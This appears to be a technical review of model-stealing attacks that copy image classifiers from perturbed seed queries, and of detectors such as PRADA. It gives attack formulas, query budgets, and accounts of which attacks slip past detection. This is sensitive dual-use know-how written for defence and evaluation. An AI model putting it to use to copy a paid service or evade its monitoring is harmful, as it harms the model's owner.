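# Detecting model extraction attacks built from perturbed seed queries

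## How a model is copied from a few perturbed samples

In model extraction, or model stealing, an attacker copies a machine-learning model using only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. The attacker trains a second model on these input-output pairs until it behaves like the first. Many companies sell this kind of access. For example, a customer might send an image over the internet and receive a prediction for a small fee. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that the open interface that makes these services easy to build on also lets customers probe them systematically.

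Some extraction attacks need very little data to start. The attacker takes a few genuine samples (the seed samples), perhaps ten images per class, and alters each one slightly to make perturbed queries. The attacker then sends these queries to the service's model (the deployed model) and trains a copy (the substitute model) on the answers. Because every perturbed query comes from a genuine sample, the traffic resembles an ordinary customer's. A detector that only looks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the deployed model's training data, therefore tends to miss the attack.

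### What the interface returns and what the attacker wants

A classifier computes a probability for every class. Some interfaces return all the probabilities, and others return only the most likely label. An attack that needs only labels works against almost any service, so many researchers assume that the attacker sees nothing else.

Attackers may want to run or sell a copy without paying for queries or for building a model. They may also use the copy to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The usual methods for crafting these need the model's gradients (how its output changes as each pixel changes), which the interface does not reveal. The attacker can use the copy's gradients instead, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool another trained for the same task. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated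 Proof of Work* (2022) calls the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance. A thief wants a copy that gives correct answers, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants one that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes.

Perturbed-seed attacks were first used to prepare for other attacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues trained a substitute for a classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, and used it to craft adversarial examples. The MetaMind classifier misclassified 84.24% of them. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The team stated that they had not designed the method to maximize the substitute's accuracy, which matters when interpreting the accuracy figures that later researchers got from it.

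A defender can look for such attacks at the level of the account or the single query. An account-level detector scores many queries from one account together, so it must keep a history. The first one for deep neural networks, *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), tests how the distances between an account's queries are distributed. A query-level detector scores each query alone and needs no history. Spreading queries over many accounts leaves an account-level detector with little data on each one but doesn't affect a query-level detector. Query-level detection is hard because a single perturbed query looks nearly normal.

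### Scoring an attack and scoring a detector

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the substitute and the deployed model give the same label. Accuracy instead compares the substitute's labels with the true labels. Suppose the deployed model labels nine of ten test images correctly and labels a truck as a ship. If the substitute gives the same label as the deployed model on eight images, including the truck, agreement is 80%. The substitute's accuracy is only 70%, because both models mislabel the truck.

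AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates attack queries from normal ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack query gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of normal queries wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of attack queries. Suppose four attack queries score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five normal queries score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The attack query scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so AUROC is 85%. With only four attack queries, catching at least 95% means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 0.3. Two of the five normal queries score above that, so FPR95 is 40%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can be unusable in practice because catching the least conspicuous attack queries may require a threshold so low that it also flags many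 normal queries.

### The extraction loop

The attack of Papernot and colleagues, which nearly all later versions follow, runs like this:

1. The attacker collects seed samples. For a classifier of handwritten digits, ten images of each digit are enough, and they need not come from the same source as the deployed model's training data.
2. The attacker sends the seeds to the deployed model and records the labels.
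3. The attacker trains a substitute on the labelled seeds, choosing a type of network that suits the task.
4. Using the substitute as a guide, the attacker makes a slightly altered version of every sample in the set.
5. The attacker sends the altered versions to the deployed model, adds them to the set with their new labels, retrains the substitute and returns to step 4.

Everything specific to the attack sits in step 4. Papernot and colleagues first tried adding random Gaussian noise, and the resulting substitutes did not learn, probably because noise does not resemble real inputs. What a substitute lacks is knowledge of the decision boundaries, the places in the input space where the label changes. Their remedy was to move each sample in a direction in which the substitute's own output is changing. They called this Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the matrix of derivatives that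 supplies the direction. In the form that Juuti and colleagues give it, the rule is

x' = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), y))

Here x is a sample already in the set, y is the deployed model's label for it, F is the substitute, and L is its training loss, which is high when F assigns y a low probability. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the same amount λ, the step size. With λ at 0.1, a pixel of 0.50 with a positive gradient becomes 0.60, and a pixel of 0.30 with a negative gradient becomes 0.20. The substitute assigns y a lower probability for the new sample x' than for x. The deployed model's label for x' then either confirms or corrects the substitute at a point where its prediction was uncertain.

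Papernot and colleagues wrote the rule with the derivative of the substitute's output for class y instead of the derivative of the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of y, so the two gradients point in opposite directions. Taken literally with a positive λ, the original formula makes the substitute more confident in y, while the loss form makes it less confident. Later papers use both forms, so results reported under the same attack name may come from different queries.

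Each round adds one new sample for every sample already in the set, so the set doubles. One hundred seeds become 200 after one round and 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 samples after ten. The attacker queries the deployed model once per sample, so ten rounds take 102,400 queries, including 51,200 for the samples added in the last round. To limit this growth, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, let the set double for only the first σ rounds and then added a fixed number κ of randomly selected new samples per round. For n seeds and ρ rounds, this cuts the total from n·2^ρ to n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 seeds, three doublings and then 400 new samples in each of seven rounds, the attacker sends 3,600 queries.

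The early queries are also the most valuable to the attacker. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) tracked the attack round by round against an ordinary convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. With the 100 seeds alone, the substitute agreed with the deployed model on about 72% of test images. Agreement rose to 89.8% after 800 queries and 96.3% after all 102,400. On a task this easy, a detector that needs a thousand queries to raise an alarm would be too late to prevent most of the leak.

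### Other ways to perturb a seed

The basic rule has a weakness that Juuti and colleagues demonstrated on two-dimensional toy data. It always moves a sample towards the nearest other class. If the substitute changes little between rounds, successive steps land on top of earlier ones and the deployed model's labels add nothing new. Their alternative, T-RND, picks a random class t other than the current one and moves the sample towards it:

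x' = x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x), t))

The minus sign lowers the loss for t, so the substitute assigns t a higher probability. Samples now spread towards all the classes, and one seed can yield several different queries per round. In the stronger version, the attacker splits the move into many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, so different pixels can move by different amounts. The same attack appears in other papers as JBRAND, JBDA-TR or Jacobian-TR.

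COLOR, from the same team, shifts every pixel in a colour channel up or down by a fixed amount, choosing the direction at random for each channel. It uses no gradients. A greyscale image has one channel, so it can only become brighter or darker. A colour image has three, which gives eight combinations of directions and can change the colour balance as well as the brightness.

*CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) changed both the perturbation and the substitute. Its perturbation method, FeatureFool, pairs each source image with a guide image from another class. An optimiser then alters the source image so that its features, the activations in one hidden layer of the substitute, move towards those of the guide while its pixels change little. A margin parameter sets how far the features must move, and the attacker uses it to place the altered image close to a decision boundary. Yu and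 colleagues justify this with the simple case of a classifier that separates two classes with a flat plane in p dimensions. In general, p points on that plane are enough to reconstruct it, whereas randomly scattered points narrow down its position only slowly.

The substitute in CloudLeak is a network already trained on a large public image collection, and the attacker retrains only its last layers on the deployed model's outputs. CloudLeak needs more data than the other attacks. In the published algorithm, every round begins with a fresh batch of natural images from the right domain, so the attacker needs roughly as many genuine images as queries.

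### How good the copies are

On handwritten digits these attacks come close to a full copy. Starting from ten seeds per class and sending about 100,000 queries, Juuti and colleagues reached 97.9% agreement on MNIST with T-RND, against 95.1% for the original Jacobian attack. On GTSRB, a set of photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, T-RND reached 47.6% and the original attack 16.9%. COLOR did better there, at 62.5%. The team suspected that the sign images vary so much in contrast that random colour shifts helped bridge the gap between the attacker's seeds and the deployed model's training data. (Their agreement figure is an average over classes, which keeps common signs from dominating the score.)

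The same experiments show how much the seeds contribute on their own. With ten genuine images per class, carefully chosen training settings and no perturbed queries, substitutes reached 82.9% agreement with the deployed model on MNIST and 32.0% on GTSRB. With 50 images per class, agreement rose to 93% and 47%. Perturbed queries can make up for missing genuine images, but it takes many of them. On GTSRB, 430 traffic-sign photographs plus about 110,000 perturbed queries built with T-RND gave about the same agreement as 2,150 photographs alone.

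Agreement is lower on more varied images. Moshruba and Parsa ran T-RND from 100 seeds and reached 98.4% agreement on MNIST and 80.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Agreement was 24.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, where guessing would give about 10%. COLOR, the best of their four attacks on CIFAR-10, reached 30.7%.

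In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) gave the attacker 500 seeds and 50,000 queries against a CIFAR-10 model with 94.36% accuracy. Jacobian augmentation produced a copy with 41% accuracy. The same number of queries taken from CIFAR-100, a related public collection of photographs, produced one with about 80%. In *RADEP*, Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar comparison that included CloudLeak, with 1,000 seeds and up to 100,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 copies in both studies, with no defence.

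| Study | Interface returns | Jacobian augmentation | Random targets (T-RND) | CloudLeak, pretrained substitute | Natural images from CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | probabilities | 41.0% | 43.3% | – | 79.9% |
| Sadeghzadeh and colleagues | labels only | 34.6% | 34.4% | – | 66.9% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | probabilities | – | 44.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | labels only | – | 42.8% | 78.2% | 69.4% |

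Perturbed seeds work poorly for an attacker without a pretrained model on anything much harder than images of digits and clothing. A copy with 41% accuracy has no commercial value when the original classifier reaches 94%. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not run the Jacobian attacks on their two collections of larger photographs, citing earlier evidence that these attacks perform very poorly there.

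Pretraining makes a large difference. The values in the CloudLeak column are nearly twice those in the T-RND column for the same seeds and query budget. The attack was also cheap on commercial services. Yu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier on Microsoft's platform that reached 77.93% accuracy, then copied it with 2,150 queries for about $2.15. The copy reached 76.05%. Clarifai's filter for offensive images scored 92.10% on their test set, and a copy made with 1,500 queries scored 91.60%.

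Most of the copy's quality seems to come from the pretrained network and the natural images, while the perturbations reduce the number of queries needed. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained networks on unaltered images. For the traffic signs, 2,150 unaltered images gave 70.03%, only six points less than the perturbed ones. The gap was wider for the offensive-image filter, where unaltered images gave 76.10% and perturbed ones 91.60%. It was also wider for smaller budgets. With 1,290 traffic-sign queries, the figures were 45.30% and 66.91%. The services tested date from around 2019, and their owners may have changed both the models and the monitoring since.

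A substitute can be far from a good copy and still be useful for reconnaissance. On GTSRB, Juuti and colleagues used the original Jacobian attack to build a substitute with 16.9% agreement, yet 41.1% of the adversarial examples they built on it made the deployed model output the wrong class they had chosen. The success rate was 84.8% with T-RND and only 27.5% with COLOR, although the COLOR substitute had the highest agreement of the three, so agreement is a poor guide to this kind of danger. Against Moshruba and Parsa's CIFAR-10 model, no more than 7% of such targeted examples worked, but untargeted ones, which only have to change the label, still worked 44% to 51% of the time.

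It is unclear how much an attacker gains from seeing full probabilities rather than labels alone. Juuti and colleagues found that probabilities raised agreement by at most three points, though they did help adversarial examples transfer. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that probabilities added six to nine points to the accuracy of the Jacobian copies. The studies used different seeds, networks and datasets, and the published figures don't show which difference is responsible. For this reason, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate such attacks, argues that every study should state what data the attacker holds, what they know about the deployed model's architecture and what the interface returns.

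As of late 2026, researchers still use these attacks, mostly to test defences. Chakraborty and colleagues tested their defence on T-RND and CloudLeak in 2025, and Moshruba and Parsa's tests date from October 2026. Most new attacks create their queries in other ways. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists recent examples, including AugSteal (2024), which selects informative natural images and mixes them with one another, and LCA (2025), which creates queries inside the compressed representation of the image generator Stable Diffusion instead of shifting pixels. A plain pixel-shifting attack that trains its substitute from scratch is now a modest threat to any serious image classifier. The attack is more worrying when it starts from a pretrained network, which is free to download, or when it aims to produce adversarial examples.

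### Queries from other sources

*DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarking models against theft, sorts extraction attacks by the origin of their queries into seed sample-based, substitute data-based and data-free. Substitute data are natural images from a public collection. In Knockoff Nets, the standard attack of this type, the attacker sends these images unaltered and trains a substitute model on the answers. In a data-free attack, the attacker has no real images and trains a generator network to produce synthetic ones. The generator and the substitute improve together, and the attacker typically steers the generator towards images on which the substitute and the deployed model disagree. Several of these methods use extra queries to estimate the deployed model's gradients, which the attacker cannot see. Wang and Luan describe data-free attacks as highly sensitive to the query budget.

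Natural images worked better than perturbed seeds on CIFAR-10, but only because CIFAR-100 is so similar to it. Chakraborty and colleagues also attacked a Fashion-MNIST model, using handwritten digits as the substitute data. With labels only, that copy reached 40.38% accuracy, while a copy made with T-RND from 100 clothing seeds reached 79.33%. Perturbed seeds are the better choice for an attacker who has a few of the right images but no large collection of similar ones. Attackers may well be in that position with specialised data, such as medical scans or images of factory defects.

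The defender's problem depends on the type of query image. Natural substitute images differ somewhat from the deployed model's training data and are usually unrelated to one another. Images from an untrained or half-trained generator can look unlike anything a customer would send. A perturbed seed passes as a normal image and differs from one in that it was made by altering another image.

### Traces that perturbation leaves

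In the basic loop, every perturbed query closely resembles an earlier query from the same attacker, called its parent. After ten rounds, each seed has grown into a family of 1,024 near-duplicates. Ordinary customers also send similar images, such as successive video frames of one road sign, but rarely in families of that size.

The distance between parent and child is also unusually regular. When every one of d pixel values moves by exactly λ, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two images is λ√d. For a digit of 28 × 28 pixels and a step size of 0.1, that is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, whatever the image shows. COLOR produces the same constant. In practice, some distances are shorter because the attacker cuts off pixel values at the limits of the permitted range. When Juuti and colleagues plotted the distance from each query to its nearest earlier query, normal traffic gave something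 close to a bell curve and the attacks gave sharp spikes. Iterative versions of T-RND make the distances less regular, since different pixels can move by different amounts, but the maximum perturbation still limits the distance.

Position relative to the decision boundaries is the only one of these traces that can be detected from a single query. Gradient-based perturbations push samples towards the substitute's decision boundaries, which get closer to the deployed model's as the substitute improves. In the early rounds the substitute's boundaries are inaccurate, so the first perturbed queries may lie well inside one of the deployed model's classes. COLOR doesn't use gradients and doesn't systematically push samples towards a boundary.

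CloudLeak is nearly the opposite of COLOR. It deliberately places its queries near decision boundaries, but in the published algorithm it sends the service only altered images, each made from a different natural image. The original images never appear in the account's history, and the alterations have no fixed step length. An attacker with little data has to reuse images, which produces near-duplicates and makes the attack easier to detect. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, ran CloudLeak with 1,000 starting images and a budget of 100,000 queries, or about 100 queries per image.

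## Distances between an account's queries

Account-level detection began with decision trees, models that classify an input through a chain of simple tests on its features. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) estimated how much of such a tree each account's queries had revealed. Its monitor trains a tree on the account's queries and answers, then measures how much that tree reduces uncertainty about the class on a validation set. It divides the result by the same figure for the owner's tree and warns the owner when the ratio passes a threshold. A second version needs less computation. It records only the range of feature values that the account has sent to each leaf (an endpoint of the chain) and estimates what share of the input space those ranges cover. Both versions can pool accounts that may be working together. In one test, ten accounts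 each sent 1,000 queries, and the highest score was 28% for a single account, 51% for three pooled accounts and 69% for five. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) judged that the approach does not extend to neural networks. The second version clearly doesn't, since a neural network has no leaves. The first could train a network instead of a tree, but doing that for every account would take a lot of computation.

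PRADA measures only the distances between an account's queries. It does not estimate what the account has learned, and it requires no knowledge of the deployed model's parameters or training data. The distance between two points picked at random from a bounded space, such as a cube, nearly follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary customers' queries to behave in much the same way. An attacker who perturbs seeds controls how far each new query lies from the one it was made from, so the attack's distances should not form a bell curve.

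### The algorithm

PRADA processes an account's queries one at a time:

1. The deployed model assigns the new query to a class, c. For each class, PRADA keeps a set of stored queries called the growing set, G_c.
2. If G_c is empty, PRADA stores the query there and waits for the next one.
3. Otherwise, PRADA measures the distance from the query to every member of G_c. It adds the smallest of these, d_min, to a list D that covers all classes together.
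4. If d_min is greater than the class's threshold T_c, PRADA also stores the query in G_c. It then resets T_c to the mean minus one standard deviation of the d_min values of the stored queries, unless that would lower T_c.
5. Once D holds more than 100 distances, PRADA sets aside any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.
6. PRADA computes a statistic called W on the remaining distances and raises an alarm if W is below δ, a threshold that the defender chooses.

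Steps 5 and 6 run again after every query. The alarm switches off if W rises back above δ, so a defender has to act on the first alarm or at least record it.

The threshold T_c keeps near-duplicates out of storage. Suppose a class has three stored queries with d_min values of 0, 6 and 7 (the first query in a class counts as zero). The mean is 4.3 and the standard deviation is 3.1, so T_c is 1.2 and PRADA stores almost everything. As more distances of 6 or 7 arrive, the initial zero affects the mean and standard deviation less, and T_c rises. PRADA then stores only queries that differ noticeably from those it already has, but it still records the distances of the others in D.

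W comes from the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check of whether a set of numbers could have come from a Gaussian distribution. For n distances,

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance and d̄ is the mean. The weights aᵢ are constants that depend on where the ordered values of a Gaussian sample of size n would fall on average. The denominator measures the total spread of the distances. If the distances are spaced like a Gaussian sample, the numerator almost equals the denominator and W is close to 1. Clumps and lopsided tails make W smaller. Juuti and colleagues also tried two other normality tests, Anderson-Darling and K-squared, and chose Shapiro-Wilk because it gave the widest gap between benign traffic and attacks.

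Statisticians usually convert W into a p-value, but PRADA compares W itself with δ. This is sensible because a threshold on the p-value would eventually flag almost every customer. Real distances are never exactly Gaussian, and with enough of them even a trivial departure becomes statistically significant.

### How a spike lowers W

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of λ = 0.1 puts a perturbed MNIST digit at a distance of 2.8 from its parent. If keeping pixels within that range cancels the change to 40% of them, the distance falls to about 2.2.

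Ten distances are enough to show the effect on W, although PRADA requires more than 100. Suppose an ordinary customer's distances are 5.0, 5.6, 6.0, 6.3, 6.6, 6.9, 7.2, 7.5, 7.9 and 8.5. With ten values, the Shapiro-Wilk weights are 0.5739 for the gap between the largest and the smallest, 0.3291 for the gap between the second largest and the second smallest, and 0.2141, 0.1224 and 0.0399 for the remaining pairs. The weighted sum is 3.21 and its square is 10.30. The denominator is 10.35, so W is 0.995.

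Suppose that five of the distances are 2.8, because they come from perturbed queries, and the other five are 5.0, 6.0, 6.6, 7.2 and 7.9. The squared sum is 32.1, the denominator is 39.9 and W drops to 0.80. With eight distances of 2.8 and only two natural ones, 6.0 and 7.2, W is 0.54. Multiplying all the distances by the same number does not change W, so W is the same whether the defender scales pixels from 0 to 1 or, as Juuti and colleagues did, from −1 to 1.

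Later rounds of the attack can create further spikes. A distance of 2.8 will usually be below T_c, so PRADA doesn't store the perturbed image and instead compares any images made from it with the original seed. If half the pixels move in the same direction twice and the other half move back, the second-round image is 0.2 × √392 ≈ 4.0 from the seed. This may be why Juuti and colleagues saw spikes at several values when they plotted the attacks' distances.

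PRADA can also miss the link between a perturbed query and its parent, because it compares a query only with stored queries of the same predicted class. When a perturbation changes the deployed model's answer, the parent is stored under a different class, so PRADA measures the distance to an unrelated image instead. The queries that are most useful to the attacker for locating a decision boundary therefore add least to the spike.

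### Tests on digits and traffic signs

Juuti and colleagues replayed four attacks, query by query, against their own MNIST and GTSRB models. Three were the perturbed-seed attacks from the previous section: the original Jacobian attack, T-RND with a large step of 64/255, and COLOR, which they ran only on GTSRB. The fourth, an older attack by Tramèr and colleagues, starts with images of random pixels and searches along lines between them for the decision boundary.

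The team simulated normal traffic from 30 customers who each sent 6,000 images. Some sent images from MNIST or GTSRB. Others sent digits from a US Postal Service collection, Belgian traffic signs or random pixels, to check that PRADA tolerates data unlike the training set. The team divided each customer's traffic into 120 chunks of 50 queries and counted each chunk with at least one alert as one false alarm. Another test imitated a car approaching a road sign. It used 207 sequences of 30 photographs, and each sequence showed one sign from closer and closer.

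| Deployed model | δ | False alarms (share of chunks) | Jacobian attack | T-RND | COLOR | Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.95 | 0% | 120 | 140 | – | 5,560 |
| MNIST | 0.96 | 0% | 120 | 130 | – | 5,560 |
| GTSRB | 0.87 | 0% | 430 | missed | 550 | 5,020 |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.6% | 430 | missed | 480 | 5,020 |
| GTSRB | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out the sign sequences | 430 | 440 | 440 | 5,020 |

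The last four columns give the number of queries the attacker had sent when PRADA raised the alarm. On MNIST, with δ at 0.96, the alarm came after 120 to 130 queries, of which the first 100 were seeds. It could hardly have come sooner, because the first query in each of the ten classes produces no distance, so D cannot hold more than 100 distances before the 111th query. On GTSRB the attacker had 430 seeds, and most alarms came within about 50 queries of the first perturbed image. PRADA took 5,000 queries to detect the attack of Tramèr and colleagues, but the delay does the defender little harm, since that attack had reached only 6.3% agreement on MNIST after 100,000 queries.

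When the alarm is raised, the attacker already has the deployed model's labels for the seeds. In the MNIST experiments described earlier, those labels alone gave 82.9% agreement, so blocking the account prevents only the last 15 percentage points. Blocking helps more against reconnaissance, because perturbed queries make targeted adversarial examples succeed more often. Without perturbed queries, 6.5% of these examples worked on the MNIST model and 16.9% on the GTSRB model, compared with 39.3% and 84.8% after the full T-RND attack.

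T-RND evaded PRADA on GTSRB because of its step size. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a step of 64/255 in every value has a length of 13.9, compared with 5.5 for a step of 0.1. The longer steps happened to produce distances similar to the natural ones between traffic-sign photographs. Raising δ to 0.94 exposed the attack but also produced many false alarms on the sequences of approaching signs. Photographs within a sequence are close together and different sequences are far apart, so their distances closely resemble those of an attack. Juuti and colleagues concluded that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment. A traffic-sign classifier is likely to receive such sequences from cameras on moving cars, so its owner would have to choose between missing T-RND and flagging legitimate queries.

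The zero rates in the table also need some caution, because Juuti and colleagues chose the δ values after plotting false alarms for the same simulated customers. The rates show that a threshold with no false alarms exists for those customers, but not how often PRADA would flag new ones. For a real service, the team suggests that the owner start with a training period of only trusted traffic, then set δ to the highest value that raises no alarm. Even a low rate adds up over many queries. If 0.6% of chunks raise false alarms, a customer who sends 6,000 queries would trigger an alert in 0.7 chunks on average.

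### Memory and speed

PRADA has to store whole images for every account. The stored sets grow more slowly as an account sends more queries, because fewer new images differ enough from the old ones. Juuti and colleagues measured the storage for customers who had sent 6,000 queries:

| Source of the queries | Images stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3,374 | 1.9 MB |
| US Postal Service digits | 1,804 | 1.0 MB |
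| GTSRB signs | 3,025 | 28.1 MB |
| Belgian signs | 3,254 | 30.2 MB |

Attackers' queries took up less space because they were detected early. On MNIST, PRADA had stored about 98 images (55 kB) by the time it raised the alarm, which is close to the number of seeds. The team judged a few gigabytes for a few hundred simultaneous clients reasonable for a cloud service. At 30 MB each, 100,000 accounts would need 3 terabytes, even with such small images. An owner whose model accepts larger photographs would have to shrink them or compare compressed features.

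PRADA's running time grows with the history because it compares each query with all stored queries of its class and recomputes W on the whole list of distances. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured an average running time of 0.47 seconds on a Tesla K80 graphics processor, with 500 queries per account to a CIFAR-10 model. PRADA had stored an average of 471 of those 500 images per account, so the growing set saved almost no memory at that stage.

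### Whether normal traffic fits a bell curve

PRADA is based on a geometrical fact about the distance between two random points, but it records the distance from each query to its nearest stored neighbour, which tends to shrink as the history grows. The list D also mixes classes with different typical distances. For example, handwritten 1s differ less from each other than 8s do. The geometry therefore doesn't guarantee that an honest customer's distances will form a bell curve, so the case for PRADA has to be empirical.

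The evidence that distances between benign queries follow a Gaussian distribution is mixed. Juuti and colleagues could set the detection threshold δ at 0.96 on MNIST without a false alarm, and the Belgian signs and random pixels also gave distances close to Gaussian. Distances between GTSRB photographs were further from Gaussian, so the researchers had to lower δ to 0.87.

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes. They simulated 10,000 normal users and 10,000 attackers for each attack, and PRADA wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of the normal users. The last four columns show the percentage of attackers that PRADA caught.

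| Deployed model | Queries per account | δ | Jacobian attack | T-RND | Images from the other CIFAR collection | Images from TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 0.973 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 0.550 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 0.953 | 67.3 | 73.5 | 0 | 0 |

With 500 queries to the CIFAR-100 model, keeping false alarms this rare required a δ of 0.550, which suggests that the distances for some normal users were far from a bell curve. That is about five images for each of the 100 classes, which may be too few for the distribution of nearest distances to stabilize. With 1,000 queries, δ could rise to 0.953. PRADA's premise seems to hold better for accounts with a long history and models with few classes, but waiting for a long history lets an attacker collect more labels.

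PRADA took many more queries to raise an alarm here than the 120 it took on MNIST, but the two tests aren't comparable. Juuti and colleagues replayed each attack from its first query. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues gave each simulated attacker a random selection from the 50,000 queries that an attack had generated, kept in their original order. That attack started from 500 seeds, so about 100 queries came from each seed. A random selection of 100 queries contains only about ten pairs from the same seed, while a selection of 500 contains about 250. PRADA can find a spike only if queries from the same seed appear in the same account. The experiment is therefore closer to an attack spread over many accounts, which a later section covers, and PRADA did fairly well once an account had sent 500 queries.

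### Attacks that leave no spike

The last two columns of the table show the results for Knockoff Nets, which uses unaltered photographs. These images weren't made by perturbing the account's earlier queries, so their distances have no spike. PRADA caught at most 4.4% of such attackers. On CIFAR-100, with 1,000 queries, the AUROC for attackers using CIFAR-10 images was 12.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In most pairs of an attacker and an honest user, the attacker's distances looked more Gaussian, and no choice of δ would have helped.

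*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up paper by four of PRADA's designers and one other researcher, acknowledges that the distance test does not generalise to Knockoff Nets. It presents a separate filter that checks, one image at a time, whether a query resembles the deployed model's training data. On a traffic-sign model, the filter flagged 99% of unrelated photographs and accepted 99% of genuine signs. On a model for 256 kinds of everyday object, whose training images resemble the attacker's, it flagged only 63% of the attacker's images and rejected 44% of the genuine ones. The filter complements PRADA because it targets unfamiliar images, while PRADA targets near-duplicates. Atli and colleagues argued that neither would stop an attacker with plenty of natural images from the right domain, because those queries would look like any customer's.

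Natural-image attacks that evade PRADA can also produce better copies than perturbed seeds. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) reported in *ActiveThief* that their attack, which uses the current substitute to choose the most informative images from a public collection, evades PRADA. In an earlier version of the work, *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), 30,000 such queries gave 98.2% agreement on MNIST and 86.7% on GTSRB when the deployed model returned only labels. T-RND had reached 47.6% on GTSRB with more than three times as many queries, although the two teams attacked different networks and calculated agreement differently. An attacker with access to a large public image collection would probably choose this method even if PRADA did not exist.

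CloudLeak may pose a similar problem when the attacker has enough images to use a new one for each query, since PRADA then has no parent to compare the query with.

Synthetic images can also evade detection. In *ES Attack* (2020), Yuan, Ding and colleagues started with images of random noise and adjusted each one until the current substitute model gave a randomly chosen set of class probabilities. The attack needs no genuine images, yet its copy of an MNIST model reached 92.0% accuracy, against 99.1% for the original. When they ran PRADA on the attack's first 300,000 queries, it flagged none.

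Yuan and colleagues suspected that the distances between their images were too small for PRADA to detect. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the algorithm, because W depends on the shape of the distribution, not its scale. A more likely reason is that each image starts from its own independent noise, so the distances between images should be close to Gaussian, like those of the simulated customers who sent random pixels to Juuti and colleagues' models. If so, the tolerance for unusual customers that keeps PRADA's false alarms down would also let this attack through.

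The same test showed that PRADA is slow. It took about 33 hours to process the 300,000 images, or 2.46 images per second, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it is impractical for a commercial service. Part of the delay probably comes from the implementation, since a modern processor can compare one small image with several thousand others in milliseconds. But the work per query also grows with the query history, and the full attack on MNIST takes around 120 million queries. At the measured speed, PRADA would need a year and a half to process them. A cap on queries per account would stop a single-account attack of that size much sooner.

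## Learned measures of similarity across an account's queries

PRADA compares queries pixel by pixel. Later account-level detectors pass each query through an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, and then compare the lists. Some search an account's history for near-duplicates, the clearest sign of perturbed seeds. Others check whether an account's queries as a group resemble the deployed model's training data.

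### Why pixel distance is a poor guide

Images that look the same can be far apart in Euclidean distance. Shifting a 28 × 28 image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The distance between the two images is √784 = 28, the largest possible for that size. Photographs change less, but Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) found in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a small rotation or shift could still change the distance enough to evade a detector. Brightening a 32 × 32 colour image by adding 0.05 to every value moves it by 0.05 × √3,072 ≈ 2.77, although it looks almost unchanged.

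The usual perturbed-seed attacks don't rotate or shift images, but their steps can still be too long for pixel distance to match a query to its seed. Chen and colleagues report a threshold of 5.069 for a version of their detector that used pixel distance on CIFAR-10. A Jacobian step of 0.1, with a length of up to 5.5, is therefore borderline. The large T-RND step, at up to 13.9, is far outside the threshold, even though the query still shows the same object as its seed. A higher threshold would also match unrelated photographs with similar colours, such as two aeroplanes against a blue sky. PRADA tests the shape of the distance distribution instead of setting a cut-off for closeness, so it can't identify which queries share a seed.

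Researchers are still working on how to measure similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) observes that no single measure fits all the attacks that rely on a model's answers. It distinguishes the measure a detector is meant to use, such as Euclidean distance, from the approximation the detector computes, which may involve splitting each query into windows.

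### Nearest neighbours in an encoded history

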